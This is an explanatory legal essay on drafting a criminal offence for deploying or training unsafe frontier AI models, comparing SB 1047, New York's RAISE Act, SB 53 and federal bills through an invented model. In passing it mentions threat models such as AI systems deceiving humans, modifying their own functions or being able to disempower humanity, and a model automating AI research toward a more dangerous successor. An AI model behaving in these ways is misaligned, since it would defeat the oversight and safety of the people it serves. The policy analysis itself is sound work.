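# Defining the crime of deploying an unsafe frontier AI model

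## What the definition of the offence has to settle

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Statutes usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, their cost or the developer's revenue. In the past few years legislators have begun to place duties on the companies that build them, largely out of concern that a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. Making it a crime to deploy an unsafe frontier model would go much further. Anyone drafting that crime has to settle what act counts as deploying, which models the statute covers, what makes a model unsafe and where the act takes place.

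The laws now in force take a different approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks for frontier AI through June 2026, including California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois S.B. 315 and the code of practice under the EU AI Act. Under all nine, the developer adopts a safety framework, publishes it (often with redactions), assesses the risks of its model and mitigates them. None of these measures makes deploying an unsafe model a crime in itself, and CSIS mentions no such crime in its account of the enacted laws. This is only fair evidence that no such crime exists, because CSIS compared AI frameworks and did not search every criminal code. CSIS also found that the strictest state proposals failed while milder ones, closer to what the industry already did, became law, and a deployment crime would depart from that pattern.

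### From training to published weights

To train a model, the developer's computers process an enormous body of data and adjust the model's weights step by step. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and for the largest models people write it as a power of ten, such as 10^26. Training produces a file containing the weights, and whoever holds that file can run the model and modify it.

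Testing overlaps with training and often continues long after it. Staff or outside evaluators give the model tasks, including dangerous ones in a simulated setting, to find out what it can do. Internal deployment follows, when the developer uses the model for real work inside the company, such as writing its software. The developer may then give access to a limited group of outside partners, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model in April 2026. API access is wider. Customers send requests over the internet while the weights stay on the computers of the provider or a cloud company, so the provider can still filter requests or cut a customer off. Open-weights publication lets anyone download the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

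An invented case makes the choices easier to follow. A developer in California trains a model, M, on computers in another state, using an estimated 1.08 × 10^26 operations. In tests, M completes a simulated attack on a computer network in 6 of 10 runs. The rest of its history looks like this:

| Date | What the developer does with M |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Starts using M internally |
| 1 April | Gives 40 partners access |
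| 1 May | Opens a public API, with customers in New York and Germany |
| 1 August | Publishes the weights |

Between March and August the thing that changes is who can reach M, and how much control the developer keeps.

### The elements of an offence

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into elements, the separate facts that the prosecution must prove. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that American legislatures can adopt or adapt, sorts the external facts into conduct, attendant circumstances and results. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* uses the plainer labels "conduct element", "circumstance element" and "result element". The defendant's state of mind is a further element.

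The simplest clause would be "No person shall deploy an unsafe frontier model." Deploying is the conduct element, and the circumstance elements are that the thing deployed is a frontier model and that it is unsafe. There is no result element, so the crime is complete on the day of deployment even if nobody ever uses the model to attack a network. Drunk driving has the same structure, with driving as the conduct and intoxication as the circumstance. An opinion piece on the progressive news site Common Dreams uses this comparison to argue that AI executives should face prison, but also argues that prosecutors can rely on existing laws. The second argument fits poorly with the comparison, since legislatures made drunk driving punishable without an accident by writing an offence that requires none.

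Under the *Model Penal Code*, a failure to act is sufficient conduct by itself only if the offence expressly says so or another law imposes a duty to act. Suppose M's developer first learns in June how dangerous M is and leaves the API running. If "deploy" means opening access, the act was complete on 1 May, before the developer knew this. A prosecutor could argue that serving each new request is a fresh act, but a drafter would do better to settle the question by including failure to withdraw in the clause.

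The *Model Penal Code* has four grades of mental state that could apply to the circumstance "unsafe". A manager acts knowingly if she is aware that M is unsafe. Awareness of a high probability is enough, unless she actually believes that M is safe. She acts recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that M is unsafe, and negligently if she should have been aware of such a risk but was not. Purpose, the highest grade, adds little here, because for a circumstance it requires only that she know of it, or believe or hope that it exists. A manager who read the test report and released M anyway is probably at least reckless, while one who never opened the report may be only negligent.

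Small drafting choices can change which of these managers is guilty. If a clause does not specify a mental state, the *Model Penal Code* requires at least recklessness. If the clause begins with "knowingly", that word applies to every material element unless a contrary purpose plainly appears, so the prosecution must prove the manager knew both that she was deploying M and that it was unsafe. A manager who sincerely thought that success in a simulation proved nothing about real networks could then raise that belief as a defence. A mistake about the meaning of the law is ordinarily no defence, so it would not help a manager who understood what M could do but thought the statute's word "unsafe" did not cover it. Elements that only establish jurisdiction or venue require no mental state, so M's developer would not have to know that it had customers in New York.

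Prosecutors then have to prove each element to the criminal standard. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact necessary to constitute the crime. The case concerned a 12-year-old boy accused of stealing $112 from a pocketbook. The trial judge had found against him on a preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard, and acknowledged that the proof might not meet the criminal one, so the choice of standard can decide a case. Each requirement added to the definition is therefore one more thing to prove beyond a reasonable doubt, and vague wording makes that harder.

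### Strict liability and the food and drug model

Strict liability means guilt without proof of intent, knowledge or negligence as to one or more elements. American food and drug law is the obvious model for a deployment crime because its central offence has the same structure. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* prohibits "the introduction or delivery for introduction into interstate commerce" of any food, drug or other listed product that is adulterated or misbranded. Introducing the product is the conduct, its being adulterated is a circumstance, and the offence doesn't require anyone to fall ill.

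Mental state still affects the penalty. Under the penalty provisions of the U.S. Code, a first violation carries up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, whatever the defendant knew. Intent to defraud or mislead raises the maximum to three years and $10,000. A person who knowingly and intentionally adulterates a drug, in specified ways that have a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm, faces up to 20 years. A shipper who received the goods in good faith, with a signed guaranty from the supplier that they were not adulterated, is exempt from the basic penalty. The government can also impose civil fines, but once it assesses one for a shipment of adulterated food, it may not punish the same person criminally for that shipment.

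Two U.S. Supreme Court cases established how far the offence reaches into a company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them across state lines. The shipments were misbranded and, on one count, adulterated. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president, Dotterweich, and the Court upheld the conviction. It held that the law does not require "awareness of some wrongdoing", and that the offence covers everyone with a responsible share in the forbidden transaction. It left prosecutors, trial judges and juries to decide which employees those were. Justice Murphy, dissenting, pointed out that there was no evidence Dotterweich had known of the shipments. He argued that if Congress wanted to punish officers because of their position, it had to say so clearly in the statute.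 A drafter can easily meet this objection by specifying which managers the offence covers.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) involved a much larger company and a related offence, letting food become adulterated while holding it for sale after interstate shipment. Acme Markets had about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. Food and Drug Administration inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse a year after the agency had written to its president, Park, about similar conditions in Philadelphia. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, where he said that he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. He was convicted and fined $50 on each of five counts. The Court upheld the conviction because the law gives responsible managers a duty to prevent violations as well as to correct them. But it also held that the law does not require what is "objectively impossible".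 If a manager produces evidence that he was powerless to prevent the violation, the government must still prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it.

This makes the rule for managers somewhat less strict than its reputation. Justice Stewart, writing for three dissenters, thought the majority was describing a negligence standard, and he agreed with that standard. He objected that the trial judge had told the jury little more than to convict Park if it found him responsible. Still, neither case required proof of intent or knowledge. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit the crime to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but the conference with the House dropped the change. Prosecutors still use the section. TRAC's *21 USC Sec. 331*, a page of federal court statistics, lists 32 prosecutions and 44 convictions for part of fiscal year 2026, but does not separate strict-liability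 cases from those with proof of intent.

### Where the weight falls

The case for applying this model to AI starts with the difficulty of proving a guilty mind. A practitioners' guide on the legal commentary site Mondaq describes generative models as so complex that their behaviour is largely unexplainable, with capabilities that can surprise their developers. It suggests that this unpredictability arguably shields developers from liability for crimes that require knowledge. Lower standards, such as recklessness, have not made conviction easy either. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw and disregarded it, but the jury acquitted.

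The same unpredictability is also the best argument against strict liability, under which a manager could be convicted for a capability that nobody foresaw. The court in *Dotterweich* answered that the hardship should fall on people who can at least inform themselves rather than on a helpless public. This is persuasive for a warehouse, because someone can look for mouse droppings. It is fairly persuasive for M too, because the developer ran the test and has the result. It is much weaker for a danger that no available test would have revealed. The *Park* limit might not help in that case, because it protects people who lacked the power to prevent a violation, and a developer can nearly always decline to release a model.

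Strict liability also faces political resistance. In *Executive Order 14294* (2025), President Trump complained that nobody knows how many crimes federal regulations contain. The order calls strict-liability regulatory offences "disfavored" and says agencies should state a mental state for each element of a new regulatory offence. It does not bind Congress, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that it exempts national security functions. But it would matter if a statute left an agency to define "unsafe".

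Most crimes rely heavily on the defendant's mental state to separate the guilty from the unlucky. An offence without a mental element has to rely almost entirely on how it defines the conduct and the circumstances. Food law can do this because "adulterated" has a detailed statutory meaning. Under the U.S. Code's *Adulterated drugs and devices* (2010), a drug is adulterated if it contains filth, but also if its manufacture did not follow current good manufacturing practice, even if the drug itself is clean. "Unsafe" has no such settled meaning for an AI model, and the meaning of "deploy" is hardly more settled. M's developer could be prosecuted from 1 March if deploying includes a company's own use of its model, from 1 April if it means giving any outsider access, or from 1 May if it means offering the model to the public. If it covers only publication of the weights, the developer could do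 all of these things and commit no offence before August.

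## The acts that existing laws and bills prohibit

California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, in late August 2024. It included a ban that would have applied to M from 1 March, the day its developer began using it internally. The ban carried no prison sentence, and it never took effect because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The bill is still a useful starting point for a drafter. Legislators had amended it eight times by early July and rewrote its central clause again before the final vote, and several of those changes fixed problems that a criminal statute would also face.

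### Using a model and making it available

SB 1047 required the developer of a covered model, the bill's term for a frontier model, to take several precautions before training it. The developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down promptly and adopt a written safety protocol. Before putting the model to real use, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, meaning death or damage on a scale the bill specified. It had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. A developer that skipped the assessment broke these rules even if its model turned out to be harmless.

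SB 1047 barred two acts when there was an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer could not use the model for "a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of it or to legal compliance, and could not make it available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use".

The word "exclusively" makes the ban on use much broader than it first appears. Suppose M's engineers test it by having it repair real faults in the company's products. The company gets repairs as well as test results, so the purpose is not exclusively evaluation. "Reasonable" prevents a developer from describing months of ordinary work as one long test. "Foreseeably public" seems to be meant to cover leaks. A developer that gives the weights to several hundred outsiders, with nothing to stop them from sharing the file, has not published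 the weights itself but can foresee that they will probably become public.

SB 1047 puts these exceptions inside the description of the forbidden use. In a criminal version, a prosecutor would therefore probably have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the developer's purpose went beyond training, evaluation and compliance, even though the developer holds nearly all the evidence of its purposes. A drafter who thought this too hard on prosecutors could make evaluation a defence that the developer has to raise.

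SB 1047's ban applied only to a "developer", meaning whoever first trained the model or later fine-tuned it (trained it further on additional data) on a large enough scale. A cloud company that hosted the model, or a customer that used it, would not have violated this clause. The bill's definition of "person" covered only nongovernmental bodies, which excluded state and federal laboratories. The developer's duties also did not apply to the extent that they strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal contract, but the ban still covered sales of the same model to anyone else.

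### How the wording changed in two months

An earlier version of the clause, in the California bill as amended on 3 July 2024, prohibited a developer from using a covered model "commercially or publicly", or making it available for commercial or public use. M's developer could have argued that having M write its internal software was neither commercial nor public. A prosecutor would have answered that a company writes software to make money. The final text prohibits every use except those it lists, which avoids this dispute.

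The July version also required the developer to assess a model before "using" it at all, with no exception for evaluation. This was circular, because nobody can find out what a model can do without using it. The final text exempts use for training, evaluation and compliance from both the duty to assess and the ban.

A smaller change in the final text added derivatives to the ban on use. The July version's ban on making available covered both the model and its derivatives, but its ban on use mentioned only the covered model. Both versions defined a "covered model derivative" to include an unmodified copy of the model. A defence lawyer could therefore have argued that the files on the company's servers were copies, and so derivatives, which the legislature had deliberately left out of the July ban on use. A court might well have rejected this argument, but courts traditionally resolve genuine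 ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a gap of this kind is more dangerous in a crime than in a civil rule.

Legislators extended the ban to more acts, but they also made the required risk harder to prove. The July text applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm, and the final text applied if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" one. M's six successes in ten simulated attacks are good evidence of what it can do, but much weaker evidence of what will happen after release, which also depends on safeguards, who uses M and how well real networks are defended.

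### Civil enforcement

Neither version made deployment a crime, but the July text could have led to prosecution for perjury. It required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company had complied. According to the bill's official summary, this expanded the crime of perjury. The offence would have been lying about compliance, so an executive who admitted breaking the ban would not have committed it. The final text required the officer to sign a "statement of compliance" instead, with no mention of perjury.

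The choice of verb can change when a developer must file, as the deadline for the statement shows. The final text required the statement within 30 days of when the developer first used the model for anything beyond training, evaluation and compliance, or first made it available. M's developer would have had to file by 31 March, before any outsider had access. Under the July text, the period began only when the developer made the model available for commercial or public use.

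Legislators also moved the requirement of harm or imminent risk from court orders to fines. In the July version, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for any violation from 2026 onwards, but a court could order a shutdown or other injunctive relief only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. In the final version, the Attorney General could seek an injunction without showing harm or imminent risk, but needed to show one of them to seek a penalty from a developer. The maximum penalty stayed at 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 percent for later violations. If M's computing power had cost $150 million, the developer could have been fined up to $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one.

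The final version of SB 1047 is a significantly weaker precedent than earlier versions for a crime with no result element. Under the final version, a developer that released a dangerous model without incident could have faced an injunction, but it could have been fined only if the Attorney General showed that the release itself created an imminent threat.

### New York's ban, and what replaced it

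New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025. The original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined "deploy" to cover both using a model and making it foreseeably available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excluded training, evaluation and legal compliance. The penalty was again civil, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

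This definition is easier to apply than SB 1047's because "one or more third parties" is enough, so nobody has to decide whether a release to 40 partners is commercial or public. The ban also connects the risk to the act of deploying. Publishing M's weights could create a risk that the filtered API did not, so a court could find that the developer broke the law on 1 August without ruling that everything it had done with M since March was illegal.

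An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban from the RAISE Act and rebuilt the Act around published safety frameworks, following California's SB 53 of 2025. In SB 53, "deploy" means giving a third party access to a frontier model, whether to use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. The definition excludes the developer's own use and access given to a third party primarily for developing or evaluating the model. SB 53 requires developers to publish information about a new model when they deploy it, but does not prohibit deployment.

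The definition of "deploy" in New York's 2025 text covered a company's internal use, while the one in California's SB 53 excludes it. If a criminal statute used the word without defining it, a court would have to choose between the two meanings.

### A crime of defying an order

In December 2024, five U.S. senators led by Mitt Romney proposed prison sentences in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. Under the bill, anyone seeking to deploy a covered frontier model would have to notify the office, run an evaluation it designed and submit the results. The under secretary in charge could then open a review of up to 90 days, and could prohibit deployment after finding chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security that the developer had not sufficiently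 mitigated. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

A crime became possible only at the end of this process. Anyone who knowingly deployed a model that the under secretary had prohibited would have faced up to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors would have had to prove to a jury that the order existed and that the defendant knowingly deployed the model in spite of it, but not that the model was unsafe. The U.S. Senate bill gave the under secretary five days after a review to notify the developer of a prohibition, and a copy of that notice would have been strong evidence of knowledge.

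The offence would have been fairly easy to prove but also easy to avoid, because an initial review could begin only after the office received a developer's notice. A developer that told the office nothing would receive no order and so could not commit the crime. The bill also did not expressly require a developer to wait for the result of a review, though regulations might have added that rule. A developer that broke any requirement of the bill could still face a civil fine of up to $1 million a day. If M's developer gave its partners access on 1 April without notifying anyone, the fines could have reached $122 million by the time it published the weights on 1 August. The company would have to pay those fines, but no manager would go to prison.

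The definition of "deploy" is also unclear about API access. It covers an action by a developer to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a covered model "outside the custody of the developer", including an open-source release. API access is deployment if the last phrase describes where the users are, but not if it describes where the model is, because the weights never leave the developer's custody. The first reading is more natural, since "otherwise provide access" would add little if the developer always had to hand over the model. But a defendant facing 10 years would argue for the second, and a drafter could remove the doubt by adding "including through an API".

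The same definition narrows the phrase "no person may deploy", because only a developer can deploy a model. A thief who stole M's weights and published them would therefore not have committed this offence. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model counted as a developer, even if another company had built it. The penalty clause of the U.S. Senate bill applies to a person "determined" to have deployed a prohibited model. A criminal statute would normally say "convicted", and "determined" leaves room for argument about who decides. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

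### Developing or deploying superintelligence

The most severe proposal of 2026 would punish building a model as well as releasing it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, outlined the bill on 3 September in a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, and would pause work on less powerful advanced systems until a new federal department had rules in place. Sanders's office described the bill as forthcoming the same day, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the two introduced it on 23 September.

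The definition of superintelligence narrowed over three weeks in September. The 3 September summary included any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks. The sponsors' release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill text itself as covering systems that beat people in most domains or tasks.

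This difference matters because a prosecutor could argue that existing models already match people across a broad range of tasks, but would find it much harder to show that a model exceeds them across most. Both later accounts also omit the words about easy modification, which would have helped against a developer that kept its model just short of a dangerous ability. An alternative test, which covers systems able to disempower humanity, changed less. The sponsors added destroying humanity to it, and the later release mentions overthrowing the federal government but no longer "undermining" it.

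The pause would affect far more companies than the permanent ban. According to Stan, the section-by-section summary applies it to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start at once and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Afterwards, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Tying the pause to staffing is risky in a criminal statute because a defendant could claim that the department was fully staffed on the day in question. The jury would then have to decide whether a few vacant posts meant the pause was still in force.

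Reports differ on how the bill treats early signs of danger. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for. "Deceive humans" needs a careful definition if the characteristics trigger a ban backed by prison, because an ordinary chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. Loose wording does less damage if officials only use the characteristics to decide what to monitor.

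In both documents, people who attempt to violate or circumvent the prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the 20-year maximum would apply in some cases. The sponsors don't mention in either document what a defendant must have known. That would matter a great deal for a crime of development, because an engineer could commit it before anyone had tested the finished model. Roll Call reported on the day the bill was introduced that it did not yet have a number, and the Los Angeles Times described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

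The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, is narrower. It would tie a developer's liability to its failure to put safeguards against hacking in place before release. Two companies could release equally capable models, and only the one without the safeguards would be liable. For M, the simulated attacks would matter mainly as evidence that the developer knew which safeguards it needed.

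### The texts side by side

SB 53 appears in the table for its definition only, since it contains no ban on deployment.

| Text | Verb | Object | Exceptions | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Use commercially or publicly; make available | Covered model posing an unreasonable risk | None in the ban itself | Civil penalty | Replaced by the final text |
| SB 1047, final text | Use; make available | Covered model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk | Training, reasonable evaluation, legal compliance; conflicting federal contracts | Injunction or damages; civil penalty only after harm or imminent risk | Vetoed, September 2024 |
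| U.S. Senate bill, 2024 | Deploy (release, sell or provide access) | Model that the under secretary has prohibited | Use within the developer's custody | Up to 10 years in prison | Lapsed, January 2025 |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Deploy (use or make available) | Frontier model, if deploying creates an unreasonable risk | Training, evaluation, legal compliance | Civil penalty | Ban removed, March 2026 |
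| SB 53 | Deploy (make available to a third party) | Frontier model | Access mainly for development or evaluation | No ban to enforce | Law |
| Sanders and Casar | Develop or deploy | Superintelligence; advanced AI during the pause | None in the sponsors' summaries | Up to 20 years in prison | Introduced, September 2026 |

To apply these texts to M, we assume that M cost enough to be covered, that its risk was unreasonable and that the 40 partners used it in their businesses. For the 2024 Senate bill, we also assume that the under secretary had prohibited M before March.

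| Text | 1 March: internal use | 1 April: 40 partners | 1 May: public API | 1 August: weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Arguable | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| SB 1047, final text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| U.S. Senate bill, 2024 | No | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 (definition only) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Sanders and Casar bill doesn't fit these columns. Nothing in M's test results suggests that it is superintelligent, so the permanent ban would not apply. But the developer used more than ten times the computing power that triggers the pause. If the pause had been in force during training, the developer would have broken it before 1 March, even if nobody had ever used M.

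If the developer had waited for the pause to end, it would have needed a charter before training M and approval before releasing it. Roll Call describes that approval as a condition of "public deployment", which suggests the developer would have needed it by 1 May. The Los Angeles Times reports only that advanced systems would need approval before deployment, which might mean by 1 April.

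## Choosing between training and release as the trigger

Most of the bans described so far apply once a developer uses a model or gives somebody access to it. A drafter could start the offence earlier, at training, before there are finished weights for anyone to steal or misuse. But nobody knows then what the model will be able to do. An offence that begins with release leaves time for tests, but it comes too late for anything that goes wrong earlier, such as a theft of the weights or an accident during the company's own use of the model.

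To compare the two triggers, suppose the developer trained M for 90 days, from 1 November to 29 January, at a steady 1.2 × 10^24 operations a day. During training, the developer saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights on a given day. Each checkpoint is a model that someone can run. Engineers tested the 31 December checkpoint on the simulated network attack, and it succeeded in 2 of 10 runs. The finished model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs in February.

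### Why "unsafe" doesn't work during training

Under the clause "No person shall train an unsafe frontier model," the developer commits no crime on 1 November. M's weights are close to random numbers that day, so M can't do anything dangerous, and the circumstance element has to be true when the developer acts. A prosecutor could charge a later day, once M had become dangerous, but might still have to prove that the managers knew of the danger or disregarded it. They would usually learn of it from tests run after that day.

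Experts also cannot reliably predict the result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the size and variety of a dataset have well-established links to a model's overall performance, but it is still uncertain how particular data and training dynamics produce new capabilities. Developers can remove some harmful material from the training data, which seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons development, than against offensive text. It would probably help less with M, because the coding skill that customers pay for is also useful in a cyberattack.

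A training offence therefore needs a circumstance that people can check in November, such as the size of the run, the lack of a licence or the lack of specified precautions.

### Why compute is easier to prove than risk

The size of a training run leaves the most evidence. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international regime that would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, and estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. If the chips used to train M each averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the developer needed about 35,000 of them for the full 90 days. A run of that size leaves invoices, electricity bills and computer logs, while risk leaves no comparable record. An expert can estimate the total compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time.

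In SB 1047, the California Legislature tried to create such evidence outside the developer's control. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether they intended to train one, and keep dated access records for seven years. But these duties applied only to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. M's training averaged about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, so a cluster with a capacity of 4.2 × 10^19 could have trained it while running at a third of that capacity, and its operator would have had none of these duties. A drafter who wants these records should base the duty on the total operations a customer buys, regardless of the cluster's speed.

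However, compute is a poor measure of danger over time. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A year after M, another developer might match its ability using 1.8 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well below a limit of 10^26.

Plans can also change during a run. SB 1047 imposed its first duties "before beginning to initially train" a covered model, but whether a model was covered depended partly on how much compute its training used. Suppose M's developer planned to use 9 × 10^25 operations, but liked the results and extended the run. The run would have crossed 10^26 on 23 January, and only then would the developer have become subject to duties that had been due on 1 November. A criminal clause could instead require the precautions before a run passes a lower compute threshold. The Assembly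 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the following year's California bill, includes the similar aim that future definitions should let developers determine before training whether the law covers them, and let outsiders verify the answer.

### The case for covering training

Barnett favours acting this early mainly because nobody can reliably undo the training of a dangerous model. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a company that deleted its copies might not be able to prove to a rival government that none remained. Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training it, sometimes only a few GPUs, so officials would have to monitor many small clusters as well as large data centres. Barnett is especially concerned about models that can automate AI research,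 because a company could use one to build a more dangerous successor without releasing anything.

An offence that applied only when training ended would come too late to prevent the theft of a dangerous checkpoint. A thief who copied M's weights on 31 December would have had a model that could already carry out some attacks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) points out that authorities can stop a model from spreading by preventing its training, but it also lists milder measures, including better security for weights and access for a limited set of users. The risk of theft supports requiring strong security from the first day of training at least as much as it supports banning the run.

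California's debate was partly about how much evidence to wait for. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report that early measures may prove unnecessary, while waiting could make mitigation impossible. Governor Newsom agreed in his SB 1047 veto message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Both positions support rules that impose little burden if the model turns out to be harmless.

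### Objections to a training offence

One objection to making training an offence is that the government would be punishing research. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They expect courts to accept a system of government approval for models. Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend, because courts presume such restraints unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. An offence limited to very large training runs would answer most of the objection, because researchers could still publish and run smaller experiments. But Barnett thinks that restraining AI progress for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research as well. The objection is therefore much harder to answer if the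 law is meant to put a permanent ceiling on AI capabilities rather than only require precautions.

Critics can also object that the developer has done nothing dangerous yet. Even supporters of SB 1047 were anxious to avoid this objection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), which supported the bill, assured legislators that the bill would neither create a licensing regime nor ban AI above a certain amount of compute. The usual reply is that the law often punishes people for skipping a safeguard, even if nothing went wrong. This reply is convincing if the developer can take the precautions and then train the model. It is less convincing for a flat ban on large training runs, which would imprison someone for training a harmless model.

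The third complaint is that developers would move abroad or foreign rivals would carry on. The Los Angeles Times reports that China's continued development has been a central argument against sweeping restrictions, and that Sanders answers it by pointing to Cold War nuclear treaties. Barnett also wants international verification, and acknowledges that researchers might relocate to countries that refuse to cooperate. Moving 35,000 chips is harder than moving researchers, but a company can rent or build computers elsewhere. A release offence has an advantage here, because a developer that wants American customers has to release its model to them, wherever it was trained.

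### Bombs, reactors and products

American law already punishes people for making and possessing dangerous things. The Atomic Energy Act, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to knowingly manufacture, acquire or possess an atomic weapon, among other acts. Congress added "participate in the development of" in 2004, so the offence now also covers people who work on an unfinished weapon. The penalty ranges from 25 years to life in prison.

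The comparison with AI is weak in one respect, because someone who builds a bomb knows what it is for, while M's developer may have meant to build a programming assistant.

A reactor is a better match because it is useful but dangerous if built carelessly. The Act prohibits making or possessing one without a licence, and the U.S. Code's *Violation of specific sections* sets a maximum of ten years in prison for doing so wilfully. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant had no licence, but not that the reactor was unsafe. Mark and Scher note that developers of nuclear plants need both a construction permit and an operating licence, and they consider separate approvals for training, weight release and API access. A drafter could likewise write one offence for training and another for release, each requiring proof of different circumstances.

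Product offences usually apply only once a product is supplied. The main food and drug offence works this way, though Park's conviction concerned food still in a warehouse. A U.S. Senate bill that would create an AI evaluation programme in the Department of Energy would similarly prohibit deploying an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" unless the developer had complied with its duties under the bill. Waiting for supply makes sense for a bad batch of medicine, which the manufacturer can lock up and destroy, but less sense for M, because anyone who gets into the developer's servers can copy the weights.

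### Offences between training and release

Training without required precautions is the most practical early offence. SB 1047 also required the developer's safety protocol to include a testing procedure and the conditions for a full shutdown, which meant stopping training and any models under the developer's control. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check compliance, and the developer had to put senior staff in charge of it. An inspector could verify all of this on 1 November without knowing what M would become.

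Other parts of the bill are less suitable for a criminal statute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a June 2024 version that required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model. Nobody could honestly have given that assurance about M before training. The final text referred instead to reasonable care to avoid producing one, which is fairer but still vague.

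The Atomic Energy Act shows how to write a criminal version. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, a director, officer or employee of a firm building a reactor commits a crime by knowingly and wilfully breaking a safety rule, if the breach significantly impairs a basic component or could have if unnoticed. Basic components include anything needed to shut the reactor down safely. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine of $25,000 for each day of violation, or both. A similar AI offence could punish an officer who knowingly began M's training without a working way to stop it.

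A drafter could also make it an offence to continue training a model after a warning result. In M's case, the two successful attacks in the December tests could be the circumstance element, and the email reporting them to a manager would be evidence of knowledge. The developer would have to stop training until it had reviewed the result and strengthened its safeguards. This offence gives developers a reason not to test, or to choose tests that won't produce a warning, so the statute would have to require tests at set intervals and specify in advance which results count as warnings.

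A possession offence would cover some people whom the other offences miss, such as a thief or someone who knowingly buys stolen weights. But without an exception, M's developer would commit the offence as soon as it learned its own test results. Requiring immediate deletion is a poor solution because investigators may need the model as evidence and defenders may want to study it. It would be better to punish anyone who keeps a model after a dangerous test result but fails to report the result and secure the weights within a fixed period. The drafter would also have to decide how to treat everyone who downloads M in August, many of whom will never have seen the tests.

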